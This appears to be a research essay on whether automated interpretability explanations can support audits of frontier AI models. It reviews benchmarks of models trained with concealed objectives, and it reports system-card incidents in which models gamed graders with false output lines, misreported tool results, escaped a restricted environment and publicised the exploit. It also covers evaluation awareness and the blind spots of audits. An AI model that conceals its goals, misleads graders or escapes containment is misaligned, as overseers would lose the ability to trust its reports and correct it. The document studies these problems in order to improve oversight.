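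They tested the agent on six circuits from earlier papers. A circuit is a set of components that together perform one task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent ran experiments on each component, described its role and then grouped components with similar roles. A judge, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. One circuit has only two roles, so a random guess would be right half the time.

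The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, it listed individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, so both the agent and the judge had seen the answer. On another task, Claude gave no sign of knowing the paper but guessed a mechanism similar to the published one from the task itself.

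The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and got imperfect results even though it knew the published ones.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

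Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence. If it had only been reciting the paper, its accuracy would have stayed about the same as α rose. At lower values of α, accuracy hardly fell. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have remained despite the noise.

The published answers also have errors. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the published label would lose marks.

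They propose a check that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so heads the agent groups together should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 across the five circuits tested, published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. This check removes the grader's bias but tests only the groups, so a correct group with a wrong description would pass.

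Recall is probably a smaller problem when models grade explanations of single neurons. OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons have been public since 2023, and later models may have trained on them. But an ordinary grading prompt contains an explanation and some texts, without the neuron's layer or number, so the grader can't easily look up the neuron. An agent that knows which neuron it is studying could look up the published explanation. Testing the agent on a newly trained autoencoder would avoid this, because nobody has published descriptions of its features.

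### People as graders

Human ratings are the usual check on a model's grades, but people make errors too. In the crowdsourced study of image-model neurons mentioned earlier, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 98% earned five cents for judging 15 images. The study's best-fitting model of how error rates vary between images implies an average error rate of about 23%, with many easy images and some very hard ones.

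The study combined each image's three ratings using Bayes' rule. Let β be the probability, before anyone rates the image, that it shows the concept, and let η be a rater's error rate. If k of the three raters say yes, then

P(concept present) = β(1 − η)ᵏη³⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏη³⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)³⁻ᵏ]

With the study's default prior of β = 0.05 and an error rate of 0.2, two yes votes out of three give only a 0.17 probability that the concept is present, whereas a majority vote would count it as present. Because most images don't show a given concept, the two yes votes are more likely to be wrong than the single no vote.

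The starting probability can also come from a model. The study used SigLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase. If SigLIP puts the probability at 0.5, the same two votes raise it to 0.80. Using SigLIP made the estimates more accurate in tests against known image labels, but it also introduces the model's biases into a human evaluation.

Linear Explanations, one of the methods compared, used SigLIP to produce its explanations. For neurons in a vision transformer, its average correlation was 0.102 with the default starting probability, compared with 0.093 for the next-best method. With SigLIP's probabilities, the figures were 0.245 and 0.157, so the lead grew about tenfold. Better estimates may have revealed a real difference that noisy ratings had hidden, or SigLIP's probabilities may have inflated the scores of explanations that matched its own outputs. A starting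 probability from an unrelated model would help to show which is right.

Combining ratings reduces random error only to the extent that raters make different mistakes. If all three raters don't know what a "cornice" is, their agreement is weak evidence that their ratings are correct. The study warns that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, and recommends expert raters for descriptions that need it.

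Agreement between raters can also hide differences in leniency. Li and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with Kendall's tau, which does not change if one rater scores everything higher by the same amount. They rate human evaluation as moderately reliable and model-based scoring as less so, but their tests measure consistency, which a shared bias would not reduce.

### Crossing explainers with graders

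In a crossed design, every grader scores every explainer's explanations of the same features on the same texts. In the EleutherAI table above, that would mean filling in the empty cells. Two models are enough to illustrate this, and the scores here are invented.

| Explanations by | Graded by A | Graded by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A researcher who used only A as the grader would conclude that A's explanations were better by 0.10. With only B, the conclusion would be that B's were better by 0.02. Suppose that each score is the sum of the explanations' quality, the grader's leniency and a bonus that both models give to their own work. Then

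own-work bonus = ½ × [(0.80 − 0.70) − (0.68 − 0.70)] = 0.06

Subtracting 0.06 from the two scores that the models gave their own explanations leaves 0.74 and 0.64. A's explanations then score 0.04 higher whichever model grades them, and A gives the same explanations scores 0.06 higher than the other model does.

The experiment would cost about $12 at the prices in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, with Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scoring 200 explanations by detection. If chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated bonus from 100 features has a standard error of about 0.01, so a bonus of 0.06 would be easy to detect.

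Two models aren't enough in practice, because a difference in grading skill can look like a bias towards their own explanations. Suppose that A's explanations have a quality of 0.8 and B's 0.6. Grader A scores them accurately, at 0.80 and 0.60, while the less skilled grader B gives each only 80% of its true quality, or 0.64 and 0.48. The formula gives a bonus of 0.02, although neither grader is biased towards its own explanations. Adding other graders of similar skill would show whether A scores its own explanations unusually high.

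The design should therefore include several model families, with at least two models from each. If a model scores explanations from its own family higher than unrelated graders of similar skill do, the family shares a bias. Some additions would separate other causes:

- Repeating some gradings exactly would measure random error.
- Having an unrelated model rewrite all the explanations in one style would show how much of the bonus depends on wording.
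- Shuffled explanations would show how much each grader guesses from the texts.

A bias shared by every model in the design would still go unnoticed, because it raises or lowers the scores in all the cells together. Detecting it requires a standard that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, such as artificial features whose correct explanation is known. Human ratings can also help if the raters judge whether texts fit the explanation without seeing the models' answers.

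## Whether audits of frontier models can rely on these explanations

An auditor who suspects that a model hides things from its users can search the explanations of the model's features for words like "deception" and "concealment". How accurate the explanations need to be depends on how the auditor uses the results. Messick's view of validity implies that the same explanations can be good enough for one part of an audit and useless for another.

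### Three uses of a label

| Use | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | This feature deserves a closer look | The autoencoder has a feature for the behaviour, the label mentions it, and enough of the search results are correct to be worth checking |
| Supporting a claim | The model represented deception at this point in this transcript | The label is accurate on texts like this one, and the feature responds to deception itself, not to something that often accompanies it |
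| Certifying absence | The model does not deceive | The autoencoder has a feature for every form of deception open to the model, every label mentions it, the search catches every such label, and the auditor's prompts activate the features |

An explanation score measures only the label's accuracy, usually on ordinary text rather than on the transcripts under audit. In screening, a wrong label wastes some time because somebody examines the feature next, but in certification the error can go unnoticed because nobody examines the features that the search missed.

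Claims about a transcript also tend to shift from what the model represented to why it acted. "The model represented deception" easily becomes "the model hid the error because it expected a grader to penalise it". The second claim implies that this model would have behaved differently on this prompt without the expectation. Joshi and colleagues place such counterfactual claims a level above claims about interventions, and argue that they are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

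### A search among a million features

Suppose 100 of a model's million features concern deception, and a search of the feature labels finds half of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns deception | 50 | 50 |
| Does not | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 50 of the 1,050 flagged features, or 4.8%, concern deception. This is still far better than picking features at random, where the share would be 0.01%. At five minutes each, one person could check all the flagged features in about 88 hours.

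The search reveals much less about the features it did not flag. The chance that any one of them concerns deception falls only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000, and 50 of them do concern deception.

A second check can remove false hits from the flagged list. If it accepts 90% of the true hits and 5% of the false ones, 45 true and 50 false hits remain, so nearly half of the list is correct. But this assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If a feature responds to crime fiction, a second language model given the same top texts may also mislabel it as "deception".

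Finding just one feature involved in a hidden tendency might be enough to raise the alarm. If the tendency involved five features and the search had an independent 50% chance of finding each, it would find at least one 97% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. An explainer that describes one such feature as "persuasion" may describe the other four that way too, so the search could miss all five.

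The value of a clean result depends on how often an audit would have found a problem if there was one. Suppose that an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If the audit finds such aims with probability s and never raises a false alarm, then

P(hidden aim | nothing found) = 0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

If an audit finds half of all hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has a hidden aim only to 5.3%. The audit would have to find 91% of hidden aims to lower that probability to 1%.

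### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can estimate s by auditing models whose secret they know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced the best-known of these models, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), its developers first trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knowingly exploits errors in reward models, not just that it puts chocolate in recipes.

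*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning this game. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study, and failed with one trained on data without them. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data for incriminating documents.

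When the test was repeated with an autoencoder trained only on generic data, the autoencoder did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, even when the agents could also search the training data. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. No explanation score can detect a missing feature like this, because the labels on the existing features could all be correct.

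Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to disclose it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the target. The best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the target to complete, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoder labels gave little benefit on any type of target. The sparse autoencoder tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, after a language model had removed tokens where the labels had no common theme. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances might not affect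 which features are active on such prompts.

Labels helped in at least one case, in which a model opposed AI regulation but never revealed this in conversation. Its most active features had labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent guessed the behaviour from these labels and designed questions to test its guess. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents struggled to pick out the relevant features from long lists when they did not know what to look for, as one would expect from the base rates.

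If audits detected real hidden aims 58% of the time, an audit that found none would lower the probability of such an aim from 10% to 4.5%. *AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every target had a secret and the agent had ten guesses.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for both missed saboteurs and false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and with so few models, the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The study also tested the audit as a whole, so it can't show how much any labels contributed.

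### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA) let agents discover the hidden objective without access to the training data. An NLA takes the whole list of numbers that a layer passes on at one token and describes it in a few short passages of English, so there are no features to label.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the list of numbers in place of a word and writes the description. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, measured by

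variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always predicting the mean)

The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This resembles a squared simulation score for a whole layer, since a model again predicts activations from text alone. But here the explainer and the grader train together, which could produce a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

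A false description can produce a good reconstruction of an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction does not test the added claim. Replacing that claim with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

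There is some evidence for this gap between identifying and describing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, classified the same activations better.

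Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. A related false claim might name a chronicle of Korean history that a text about Korean historical records never mentions. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards claims that are close to the truth, which would explain why the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. All the deleted claims were about the input text, and nobody tested claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones auditors care about.

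Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and give a claim more weight if it recurs at several tokens. Recurring claims about the text were more often true. But neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all, so the repetition is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

Their most careful validation concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Under this rule, a 1% chance of a false alarm in each description would make 39% of transcripts count as aware. But only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts did, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware,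 and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These results mostly match the predictions of a small nomological network. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The results therefore support a link with test-like conditions, but they don't establish that the model believed it was in a test.

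The NLA measure can also miss test awareness that the model states in writing. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA measure was lower than the rate of these written statements. The 50 described tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to the statements did not mention a test. Describing every token would be impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes around 500 tokens.

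Other researchers have tested related methods on cases with known answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They generated descriptions of how each model's activations differed from those of its original version, and recovered the word for most of the models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. One check, much like the shuffled-explanation control, swaps in a different activation while keeping the candidates fixed, to see whether the ranking changes. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring usefulness, false claims and writing quality separately as an NLA trains, since a single reconstruction score can't separate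 them.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's questions about an activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. An oracle can also build a plausible answer around the question itself. NLAs avoid this second problem because they aren't given a specific question.

### What the system cards rest on

Developers report the safety tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's system cards show how one company uses these tools, though others may use them differently. The table lists three findings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report from Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

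| Behaviour | What the NLA suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian | The model took the user for a Russian speaker | Training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model relied on an answer it had already worked out | An estimate of each feature's effect on the answer, in which "ends in 91" outweighed "ends in 92" |
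| Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added the line "No_macro_used=True" | The line was a trick to mislead a grader | The macro and the false line, both visible in the transcript |

The first finding hardly depends on the NLA any more, since anyone can read the faulty training examples. In the third, the false line is there to see, but the motive comes from the NLA. A related experiment gives the motive some support. When its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, Opus 4.6 usually gave one despite being asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did when steered with a random direction. This shows that the edited representation can influence the choice in Opus 4.6, although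 the experiment did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface and doesn't show what Mythos Preview was doing with the macro.

Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder for the April 2026 system card of Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and Anthropic selected causally important ones by gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's effect on a particular output from how sensitive the output is to that feature. This method can show that a feature matters, but not that "avoiding suspicion" is the right name for it. The card also documents actions by earlier versions of the model that would be alarming whatever the labels were. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control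 Risk*, these included escaping a restricted environment and publicising the exploit.

Anthropic also relied on behaviour when it later raised its overall assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It made the change in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Interpretability tools have a more formal role in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), describes the scoring procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from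 35% for Mythos 5.1.

How many transcripts really involved such a connection depends on the procedure's errors:

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

With a hit rate of 80%, a reported 43% means a true share of 51% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 26% if it is 30%. The rise from 35% would be real in both cases if the error rates were the same for both models. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other safety results.

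*Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme, gives a reason to doubt that readouts can establish such connections. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary transcripts, such as a model's coding error caused by misleading parameter names, and measured how often each recurred after an edit to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the transcript and, in some conditions, could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA.

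No tool helped the predictor make better predictions. Psychologists would say the tools lacked incremental validity, meaning they added nothing to what was already known. The tools' outputs usually described the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were both already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

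Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors mostly use these tools when they can't get an answer by rerunning the model, and that the behaviours in system cards are more complex and may be easier to read from activations. A readout of concealment could be valuable even if it doesn't help predict the effects of prompt edits. But most case studies in system cards don't compare the results with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell what the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive.

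### From GPT-2 to frontier models

Most of the evidence about explanation scores comes from GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings from small models and simplified tasks may not transfer to realistic ones. Most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights, which developers of frontier models usually keep private, so outsiders usually can't check explanations of those models' neurons.

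Some of the evidence should transfer to frontier models because it doesn't depend on the model. Five random texts will almost never expose an overly broad explanation of a rare feature, however large the network is. A rule that uses only the marks will succeed wherever the scoring software places them badly. But the F1 of 0.56 measured for GPT-2 XL can't be used as an estimate for Claude, whose features may be more abstract but whose explainers and graders are also much better.

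The few comparisons across models have mixed results. OpenAI found lower scores for larger models in 2023, and Heap and colleagues found that scores distinguished trained networks from random ones less well as the networks grew. Among the Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for the two smaller Haiku models but did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contain known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

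An experiment that succeeds on one Claude model may fail on another. When the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA's description and replaced the original activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Haiku 3.5 consistently ended its line with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, though a stronger form of steering worked about half the time. The Haiku experiment used the layer where earlier work had located the planning, which may explain the difference. The choice of layer also mattered in the hidden-objective test, where descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through did not.

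Success on planted behaviours also does not guarantee success on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models, but none helped with behaviours that arose naturally. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own quirk may represent the quirk unusually clearly. In *AuditBench*, models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

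### Fallible labels for screening

The best defence of automatic labels is that they can be useful for screening without being right very often. A search in which 95% of hits are false still narrows a million features to about a thousand. Scoring a million explanations by detection would cost about $5,900 at EleutherAI's prices. Labels can also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this happened with the replies in Russian, and that they could not imagine what question would have led them to the same idea.

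I find this convincing as long as someone checks the hits by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree that these tools can generate hypotheses, but point out that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and often missing for hidden objectives and deception. A search for deception can therefore produce hits that nobody knows how to confirm.

Screening also has to be worth the effort compared with other methods. Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible and by whether it beats simpler alternatives such as prompting. On *AuditBench*, autoencoder labels did not beat those alternatives. False leads can also make an audit worse. Steering the models towards honesty, which also uses their internals, lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that steered models sometimes appeared misaligned when they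 were not.

Misses are harder to notice than false leads. They may also be systematic, for instance if an explainer deliberately writes misleading labels. An auditor who skips other tests because a label search found nothing is treating the search as proof that there are no relevant features, but in the example the search missed half of them.

An auditor with time to check only 100 of the 1,050 flagged features, chosen at random, would expect to find about five that concern deception. Checking the features with the highest explanation scores first would help only if the scores were stable, but the top-ranked features can change almost completely with a new sample of texts.
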